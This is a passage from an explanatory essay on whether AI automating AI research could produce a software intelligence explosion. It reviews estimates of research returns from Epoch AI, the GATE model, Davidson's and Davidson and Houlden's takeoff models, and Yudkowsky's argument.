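| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The progress figure for SAT solvers is very rough. It combines a finding that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

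The results depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. In a young field, the number of specialists starts close to zero and grows much faster than the number of people in the wider area. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people who had written papers that also involved deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A broader count would probably have shown slower growth in research effort and therefore a higher r.

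Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the feedback loop. The computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice it needs. Neither directly measures how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips. Epoch AI therefore cautions that an r of 1 is not always the relevant threshold, and gives more weight to the chess result.

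A single growth rate constrains r somewhat but does little to constrain β. Before Erdil and colleagues used the data, their 90% interval for r ran from about 0.03 to 37.5, so the result for computer vision is a large improvement. But the interval for β in the same field still runs from 0.22 to 4.05. Their starting assumptions also allow only positive values of β, so the method could not have shown that ideas were getting easier to find in these four fields, even if they were.

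### Language models and the cost of experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this work to language models in an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range once AI did all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

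Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these estimates. The intervals are wide, and paper counts miss ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which researchers first developed for computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language. The fitted values of λ also tend to be above 1, which would mean that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one.

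Ho and Whitfill's second approach counts both staff and computing power, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing doubled about 1.88 times a year and the number of staff 1.23 times. Over a similar period, the efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.59 times a year. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they give it two thirds of the weight. With that weighting, total research input doubled 1.66 times a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. Counting only staff would give an r of 1.29.

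Counting computing power as an input changes the feedback loop even more. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the hardware for their experiments does not. If labour has a weight of one third, doubling the number of researchers increases total research input by only 26%. Software, and with it the number of AI researchers, must double three times to double research input once. This divides the effective returns by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows down. The conversion exponent η is then one third, so an explosion requires an r above 3.

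This calculation assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, although ever less efficiently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to staff, these companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a 1% change in relative prices shifts the ratio of computing to staff by about 2.6%. Values above 1 imply that labour can readily replace computing. But the largest models also grew during this period, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu count how many experiments of nearly that size a company could run, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without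 extra experiments. The same contrast appears in data from 2020 onwards. Both results depend on a rough assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on existing data will add little, and suggest controlled experiments instead. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion is less likely, because AI systems cannot improve data simply by thinking of better algorithms. They might still be able to filter existing data or generate new problems to learn from.

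Another experiment would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare their results, to show how much progress people can make with little computing power. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make many discoveries through small experiments. But a convincing test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations can afford.

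These experiments would mainly measure how much computing power limits research. To detect rising returns, researchers would have to repeat the trial with random budgets as software improves, using human teams of similar size and skill. Each doubling of the software level would slow such teams by the same proportion if β were constant, and by a smaller proportion each time if β were falling.

### Whether the data could reveal a change in returns

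Each of Epoch AI's estimates assumes that r was constant throughout the period it covers. If r was changing, an average growth rate would not show it. For example, research input in a field might double once a year for ten years, with an r of 0.8 in the first five years and 1.25 in the last five. If growth is steady within each half, software doubles 4 times in the first and 6.25 times in the second. Dividing the total of 10.25 by the ten doublings of input gives an r of 1.03. The estimate would be the same if r had fallen from 1.25 to 0.8.

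More frequent measurements would help, but there is no reliable record of even whether software progress has been speeding up. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of progress in their calculation for OpenAI, but they describe the evidence for this as weak and suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have accelerated it.

Hardware growth causes two further problems. First, as the OpenAI figures show, leaving computing power out of research input can make r look higher than it is, because spending on computing has grown faster than staff. Second, hardware may have made new software ideas possible. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Some algorithms may also be useful only at large scale, so each increase in computing power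 gives researchers new easy discoveries to make.

If so, past estimates of β already include the benefit of growing hardware, and β would be higher in a loop that runs on fixed hardware. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who builds takeoff models, lowers an estimate of r partly for this reason. The same problem would affect any attempt to show that r has risen, because a larger supply of chips might cause a run of new discoveries that seems to come from more capable software.

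People also did nearly all the research in these periods, so we can learn little from the estimates about λ or η for AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, although they regard 2024 as a borderline case. AI's contribution is now growing quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

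Nobody appears to have published an estimate of r for AI research that compares successive periods or allows r to vary over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their model does not require constant exponents, and they try to measure how strongly AI progress now feeds back into AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the introduction of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own). They also find that the gain per point has been rising recently.

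This is evidence that the feedback loop is getting stronger, but not that r is rising. The 9% figure concerns AI's contribution to research, which corresponds roughly to λη in the acceleration exponent, λη − β. Automating more tasks or having better AI researchers could raise it to 15% without changing β. The estimate is also very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

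AI companies have the data needed for a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If companies released these figures regularly, economists could estimate r for each period and check whether it changed with software capability or with hardware supply.

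### How GATE turns the estimates into a forecast

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of how AI could transform the world economy. In the model, investment pays for more computing power and better software, which allow AI to take over more tasks. This raises economic output and leaves more money to invest. Users can change the assumptions in an online version. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

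Software improves according to the standard law of motion with one addition:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ · L(A)

I is annual spending on software research, and L(A) is a factor that reduces growth as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency. Hardware follows an equation of the same form with its own exponents, and its level is the number of computations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. The exponent β here is φ in the paper.

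The default exponents come largely from Erdil and colleagues. *GATE* takes a λ of 0.4 from the chess study and an r of 1.25 as a typical value for software, which together imply a β of 0.32. The λ of 0.4 applies to research labour, but the model's input is money, and doubling research spending does not double the number of researchers, so *GATE* multiplies λ by 0.35 to get 0.14. This lowers the default r for software to 0.44 when measured against spending. For hardware, r is 5.2 measured against labour and 1.8 measured against spending. Davidson derived the 5.2 estimate from data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022.

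The model takes λ from chess but r from a wider set of fields, so its β is lower than the 0.48 found for chess. With both chess exponents, r for labour would have been 0.83 instead of 1.25, even before applying any efficiency limit.

The limit factor is:

L(A) = log(A_max / A) / log(A_max / A_0)

A_0 is the software level in 2025 and A_max is the highest level it can reach. The factor is 1 at the start and falls to zero at the limit. The default A_max is 10,000 times the 2025 level, though the paper also mentions 100,000 times, and users can choose any multiple from 50 to 100 million. *GATE* calls this parameter "highly speculative". One argument for the default is that algorithms had already improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

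L(A) falls as software improves, which acts like an increase in β. Differentiating the equation gives the size of this increase, 1/ln(A_max/A). The table shows the resulting returns at different software levels, using the default exponents and a limit of 10,000.

| Software level (2025 = 1) | L(A) | β including the limit | r for research labour | r for research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
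| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The limit affects returns from the start, even though L(A) equals 1 then, because each improvement brings the limit closer. It lowers r for research labour from 1.25 to 0.93, enough to turn an accelerating software loop into a slowing one. For hardware, where the default limit is 100,000 times the current level, it lowers the starting r for labour from 5.2 to 2.4. Economic growth in the model can still accelerate, because hardware also improves and rising output pays for more research.

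No setting allows returns to rise during a simulation. The equations permit a negative β, but users can only choose values between 0.1 and 1 for software and between 0.01 and 1 for hardware. The chosen value stays fixed, and the limit factor can only reduce returns further. Setting the software limit to its maximum of 100 million raises the initial r for labour to 1.07, but r still declines from there.

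In GATE, more capable AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. As training runs grow and software improves, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises from a default starting value of 10% to 100%. This increases output, which leaves more to spend on research. Spending is the only input to the research equations, so an AI system that is better at research doesn't achieve more per dollar. Users can lower λ to represent research that depends on human staff, but they cannot make it rise as AI replaces those staff.

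The model also combines all software progress into effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *GATE* lists this as a limitation because a single measure cannot distinguish efficiency gains from capability gains, so the model may predict the automation of some tasks too early or too late. Epoch AI did not model the two separately because too little is known about how one affects the other.

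## Davidson's takeoff models, from 2023 to 2025

Tom Davidson's takeoff models draw on many of the same estimates as GATE. The first, from 2023, also left capability gains out of the returns to research, but by 2025 Davidson explicitly allowed for them. This allowance determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down in the model's central case.

### The compute-centric model of 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

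The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks as to train AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, but anything from 10 to 100 million seems plausible. The evidence is indirect. The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives one estimate of 100 or less, based on the link between brain size and IQ. It gives another of about 100,000, based on how much language tests differ in difficulty and adjusted for the greater variety of paid work.

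The speed depends on spending on the largest training runs and on progress in hardware and software. In *Bio Anchors*, the earlier forecast that Davidson extended, hardware and software improved at steady rates until each reached a maximum. Davidson instead tied both to research effort through the standard law of motion. When the law is fitted to past data, each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles computing power per dollar about 5 times and software efficiency about 1.25 times.

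These returns take time to have their full effect. Davidson expected cumulative spending on software research to grow by 25% a year once investors recognised AI's potential, which would double software efficiency every 2.2 years. Annual spending on hardware research would grow by 17% instead of 5%. But cumulative hardware spending includes all the earlier years of slower growth, so its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%.

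AI then speeds up the research. If it does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI labour is also very abundant, the factor can reach 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's guess about how far plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The table shows how Davidson's estimate of takeoff time changed as he added detail.

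| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 |

The middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and Davidson expected vastly superhuman AI less than a year later.

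Some of the inputs soon looked too conservative. Davidson had assumed that software for general AI doubled only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in narrower fields gave one to two years. In 2023, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the model's date for the surge in AI investment, about 2034, already seemed far too late. He also suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result matches prevailing opinion. This worry applied less to the three-year takeoff, because there was no prevailing opinion on takeoff speed.

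In this model, capability determines which tasks AI can do. Any further improvement counts as more effective compute, and AI's growing ability does not raise the returns to research. A discussion of *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* raised the related problem that the model applies its penalty for parallel work to all research output. Gains from better researchers therefore shrink by the same rule as gains from more researchers, even though better researchers need not duplicate each other's work.

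The returns to software research had only the fourth-largest effect on takeoff speed, behind the amount of computing needed to train human-level AI, the distance between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%, and the penalty for parallel work. This is probably because the measured takeoff ends when AI can do all tasks, which is when a software-only loop would begin.

Davidson next modeled that loop with Daniel Eth in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper compares the growth of AI software with the growth of the research effort behind it and concludes that r is probably above 1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed hardware limits the number of experiments and that training each new system can take months, but they argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so both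 could keep getting faster. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running them. This figure leaves out capability gains, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than efficiency but are much harder to measure. For example, nobody knows how many doublings of software would equal ChatGPT's improvement in conversation over its underlying model.

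### Converting capability into extra researchers

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, proposes a way to count such gains. It counts software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, or when any other improvement, such as a more capable system, speeds up AI progress as much as that would.

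The model starts when AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI then replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The model holds hardware fixed from then on.

Software progress speeds up much less than 900-fold, because experiments still need computing power and parallel researchers duplicate work. Five surveyed AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, a mean of 5 implies that software would improve 10 times as fast. Other methods gave figures from 5 to 28 for AI of roughly this ability. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. This initial speed-up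 is a level effect, so it does not determine whether progress then accelerates.

That depends on the law of motion, in which research input now combines labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · (L^w · C^(1−w))^λ

The weight w is labour's share in producing research. Since C is fixed and L is proportional to A, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λw−β). Davidson and Houlden define r as λw/β, the returns to research labour alone, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their central values are λ = 0.6, w = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. If r covered the returns to labour and computing power together, it would be 2.4.

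### How the estimate of r reaches 1.2

The estimate starts from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
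| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment accounts for gains in capability. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable system with the same compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this gain has the same effect as about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more and choose 2.

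The second adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools that let a model act on its own. Davidson and Houlden give no measurement for the factor of 1.45. They expect large gains from these techniques but strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same.

The next two correct for the growth of hardware, which will have stopped in the modeled scenario. They allow separately for the loss of extra experiments and the loss of new algorithms that work only at large scale. The estimate of the effect of scale comes from comparing Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months. OpenAI measured the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which largely removes the benefit of larger scale.

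The last deduction accounts for progress between now and full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by ten more factors of ten, and that r falls by an equal amount with each until it reaches zero. Since r starts at 1.7, each factor of ten lowers it by 0.17. They expect about three by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. They give equal probability to equal ratios within this range, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This implies a 58% chance that r is above 1.

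### How much depends on the factor for capability

Doubling r to account for capability only changes the unit in which software is measured and does not mean research has become easier. If A stood for training efficiency, r would still be 1.4 after the first adjustment and η would be 2. Davidson and Houlden measure A in equivalent researchers, which sets η to 1 and doubles r. Capability therefore matters in this model because better systems supply more research labour, and β does not fall as new discoveries open up.

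This factor largely determines the outcome. The next table shows the results of the full calculation for other values of the factor, with the other adjustments and the proportional width of the range unchanged. In the first row, doubling training efficiency is worth no more than doubling the number of researchers.

| Doublings of research labour per doubling of training efficiency | Central r | Chance that r is above 1 |
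|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% |

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for efficiency gains alone at between 1 and 2, and conclude that r would still quite likely be above 1. But this estimate omits the deductions for fixed hardware and worsening returns that they make in their main estimate. Applying those deductions lowers r to between 0.3 and 0.6. Based on the paper's figures, then, software progress on fixed hardware is likely to accelerate only if capability gains count for much more than efficiency gains.

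Davidson later checked the factor of 2 against another source. The central assumptions imply that AI systems make research progress 4 times as fast when trained with 10 times as much effective compute. A calculation based on a survey of researchers at AI companies and an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave only 2.2 times. Davidson took this as a sign that the model may give capability too much weight. But the lower figure would mean that a company gains more from running twice as many copies of an AI than from training it with twice as much effective compute, which Davidson found implausible.

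The adjustment for experiments is equally important. The model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so if computing power for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of past progress would be due to computing power. The adjustment should then reduce r from 4 to 2 instead of 3, and the final estimate would be 0.8. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so growth in computing power has not increased the number of these experiments.

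That argument helps the estimate of r, but Whitfill and Wu's result for experiments of this size suggests that extra researchers may then achieve little. The formula for research input instead assumes that each doubling of labour speeds up progress by 23%, however many researchers there already are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which computing power is harder to replace, so output levels off at about 32 times its original level as labour grows without limit. With equal weights for labour and computing, 900 times as much labour already raises output about 10-fold. After taking over research, AI could then speed it up only about threefold more, even if ideas did not get any harder to find.

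### How returns fall towards the limit

Once AI has taken over, r changes in only one way. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from it after every doubling of software, and choose this amount so that r is zero when software reaches its limit. The time each doubling takes follows from the time of the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p = λw, which is 0.3 in the central case. Software has recently doubled about every three months in their units, so with the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

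If the limit is 40 doublings away, each doubling lowers r by 0.03. With r at 1.2, the exponent in the formula is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. With r at 1.17, the third takes 3.0% less time than the second.

| Doubling | r at the start | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 2nd | 1.17 | 11.0 days |
| 3rd | 1.14 | 10.7 days |
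| 4th | 1.11 | 10.4 days |
| 8th | 0.99 | 9.9 days |
| 21st | 0.60 | 20 days |
| 31st | 0.30 | 257 days |

Progress accelerates only until the eighth doubling, when it is just 15% faster than at the start. From the 29th doubling onwards, it is slower than when humans did the research. Software still doubles about 25 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before, mostly because of the initial speed-up. If r had stayed at 1.2, the 21st doubling would have taken less than six days instead of 20.

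Because p stays fixed, β rises as r falls. β starts at 0.25, reaches 0.5 when r is 0.6, and grows without bound as software approaches its limit. Discoveries must therefore become harder to find from the first doubling onwards, however capable the AI researchers are.

No data support this steady decline. Davidson and Houlden derive it from the assumption that progress must end somewhere, and they warn that it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much earlier if further progress requires enormous experiments, or they might stay roughly where they are until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. In neither case does r rise before it falls, although such a rise would be just as compatible with an eventual limit.

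### Where the limit is

The speed of the decline depends on how far away the limit is, the input that Davidson and Houlden trust least. They begin with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations during 30 years of learning. If the first AI to take over research needs 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that this gap is between a factor of 100 and a factor of 1 million.

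They then estimate how much more efficient learning could become. The brain has far too little experience for its size by the rules of thumb for training AI, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. They list several other gains, including closer coordination between AI systems and better learning algorithms than evolution found. Multiplying all the upper estimates gives 14 factors of ten, which they reduce to 10 because some gains may overlap. They put the total distance to the limit at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

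### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time drawing the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the limit from their ranges. They report how many years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, happen in a single year in the model. Since they attribute half of recent progress to hardware, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, GPT-2, a language model that could barely hold a conversation, came out three years before ChatGPT.

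| Version | At least 3 years of progress in one | At least 10 years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 18% |
| Including time to retrain each new system | 57% | 19% |
| Gradual boost | 59% | 32% |

Achieving three years of progress in one year usually requires little or no acceleration, because the median initial speed-up of 8 already makes software improve at a rate equivalent to four years of overall progress per year. Progress only has to avoid slowing down too quickly. Achieving ten years of progress in one year requires both that the limit to software improvement is distant and that returns stay favourable until software is close to that limit, so this result depends much more on how r changes.

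Including retraining in the model makes little difference. Each time software progress doubles in speed, training runs must halve in length, which uses up one doubling of software.

In the gradual-boost version, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. Davidson and Houlden raised the central r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit from 11 to 14 years of progress, because the simulation now includes the period for which they had deducted 0.5 from r. The chance of ten years of progress in one year almost doubles, but since both inputs changed at once, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the higher r. Davidson has said that without these two changes, the gradual version gives a slower takeoff than the main model.

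### Objections and Davidson's replies

One critic objected that the paper's formality obscures how little evidence supports it. For instance, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might save a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why it could not be 300, or 3 million. Davidson conceded that this part of the estimate was especially poorly grounded and that a much wider range would be reasonable. But he argued that a simple model with explicit guesses is better than leaving the assumptions unstated.

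Uncertainty about the upper limit mostly affects the chance of extreme outcomes. When Davidson raised the upper bound for improvement beyond human learning from 10 factors of ten to 16, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from around 15%.

Another objection was that Davidson and Houlden count better training data as software progress, although AI companies made much of their recent progress by using text that already existed on the internet. Researchers cannot find another source like it. Davidson agreed that this was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, and suggested that AI systems might instead create exercises aimed at the skills they most need to improve. If these exercises work less well than existing text did, estimates of r based on past progress are too high.

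The objection most relevant to rising returns came from a critic who, like Tadepalli, doubted that numbers can always replace talent, and so doubted that it makes sense to convert capability into extra copies. Davidson replied that the conversion only has to work for small steps. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more able has the same effect as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The model then assumes that each further standard deviation also makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

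With these figures, a tenfold speed-up takes a gain of 5.7 standard deviations in ability, which the model represents as about 500 times as many researchers. In reality, hiring 500 times as many people might never produce a tenfold speed-up. Davidson accepts this, but says that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out: representing greater ability as more researchers, and assuming that adding researchers always helps.

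This reply answers the objection only if each step in ability is worth as much as the last. If the second standard deviation made progress 1.6 times as fast and the third 1.7 times, a fixed conversion rate would increasingly understate the effect of capability. If the steps became less valuable, the fixed rate would overstate the effect. Starting with a different r can raise or lower the value the model assigns to capability, but that value still can't change as AI improves.

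The same critic gave a reason for expecting the steps to become more valuable. People have already made the discoveries that are easy for people. An AI system that understood the whole internet would approach the remaining problems differently, and might find many of them easy. The same could happen each time a new system surpassed all earlier ones. Past data on diminishing returns would then be weak evidence of how hard research is for such a system.

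Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibilities that superhuman AI unlocks new kinds of progress and that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over. They conclude that their model underestimates the likelihood of both very large and very small explosions. They reduce r from 3 to 1.7 to account for losing the discoveries that larger hardware used to open up, but they don't raise it for discoveries that better software might open up. The two effects may not balance, because some algorithms need physically larger machines. Still, if greater capability opens up research as larger hardware did, a model that includes only the loss could underestimate r.

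Davidson found the argument about new easy discoveries interesting and suggested a way to test it with human researchers. The survey behind the lower estimate of 2.2 compared typical researchers with the best ones. Davidson guessed that comparing the tenth-best researcher with the very best would show a larger difference for the same improvement in ability, because the best researcher can make discoveries that nobody else could have made first. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be hard to separate the effect of ability from that of the extra staff and computing power that leading researchers receive.

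## Better researchers, not only more of them: Yudkowsky's argument and the AI Futures Model

The argument that past diminishing returns may not apply to more capable researchers predates Davidson's models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people with essentially the same brains made every technological advance on record. Farming, science and computing each made further inventions possible, but nobody could use the gains to give researchers larger or better-designed brains. AI systems could make equivalent improvements to AI researchers, so Yudkowsky concludes that trends in human research may be a poor guide to research by AI.

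### Why a measured trend may not hold for AI researchers

The idea that even a very regular trend can change when its causes do comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976, he explained why a well-known trade-off between inflation and unemployment no longer held. Economists had observed the trade-off while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the trade-off shifted.

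Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. The trend depends on how hard better chips are to design and how fast engineers think. If human engineers double chip speed every 18 months, engineers who ran on those chips would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and would reach infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not take this figure literally, but expects research would speed up considerably. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once suggested to him that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the researchers improved, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

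The 36-month calculation assumes that β is zero, meaning that a constant number of engineers can keep up a constant pace. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for chips. With that value, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of half as long, and the total is about 42 months. The argument therefore still holds for chips when the measured diminishing returns are included.

Yudkowsky argues that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers can't achieve exponential progress, but this implication holds only if the number of engineers is constant. With β = 1.25 and λ = 1, research effort that grows by 25% a year sustains software growth of 20% a year, but progress would still slow down if AI did the research on fixed hardware.

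Yudkowsky expects more minds of the same kind to help least, larger or faster minds to help more, and better-designed minds to help most. No number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human, for example. He also describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so numbers helped, but not enough to win. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence. These examples support the view that talent is hard to replace with numbers, but they do not show how much research talent each doubling of AI software adds.

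### What human evolution, chess and economic growth show

Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by much the same process throughout. If improvements had become much harder to find, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky gives about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Over this period, brain size grew roughly linearly or slightly faster.

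The growth of the brain is also evidence that some improvements made others more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if better wiring had only let a smaller brain do the same work, selection would have favoured smaller brains. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring increased the benefit of a larger brain.

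However, selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors came to rely on it. In the terms of the standard law, research effort may have risen, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that he therefore can't conclude that improvements became easier to find, but he argues that they can't have become very small. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. Evolution would have lost most improvements much smaller than this. But this limit applies to gains in fitness, and even a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in fitness if people strongly preferred the cleverest mates.

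Even if returns were as good as Yudkowsky thinks, they would not clearly imply acceleration. If intelligence rose by equal amounts under constant selection, these equal additions to a growing total would mean that β is 1, as in Weitzman's model. If research effort were also proportional to intelligence, a self-improving AI would grow at a constant exponential rate. That rate could be very high, because engineers work far faster than evolution, but it would not rise over time. Acceleration would require β below 1 or η above 1, and the fossil record can't establish either because intelligence has no natural unit. The record is better evidence against steeply diminishing returns than for rising ones.

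Human evolution may also have involved gains that cannot happen again. Language let people build on each other's knowledge, for example, and a species can acquire it only once. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have made every such gain already. People still can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems might be able to. His argument makes further large gains plausible, but does not show that they would come more often as AI improved.

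Chess gives mixed evidence. Running the same program on exponentially faster hardware raises its Elo rating only linearly, while better programs have brought much larger gains. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The difference in rating is worth about five doublings of computing speed at the 99 points per doubling that Erdil and colleagues used for Stockfish, although the two ratings come from different sets of opponents. Because people wrote both programs, the comparison shows that software can improve quickly but doesn't show that better software makes better researchers.

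Yudkowsky thinks that science made no more real progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He mostly blames the way people organise research, which means a low λ. Bloom and colleagues interpret similar evidence as ideas getting harder to find, which means a high β. The difference matters because AI systems might organise research better. Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the American economy assumes that λ is 1, which makes r about 0.3. If λ were 0.2, the same data would imply a β of about 0.6, and researchers who avoided all duplication would have an r of 1.6. But Yudkowsky has no measurement of λ and says that the sociology of science is not his field.

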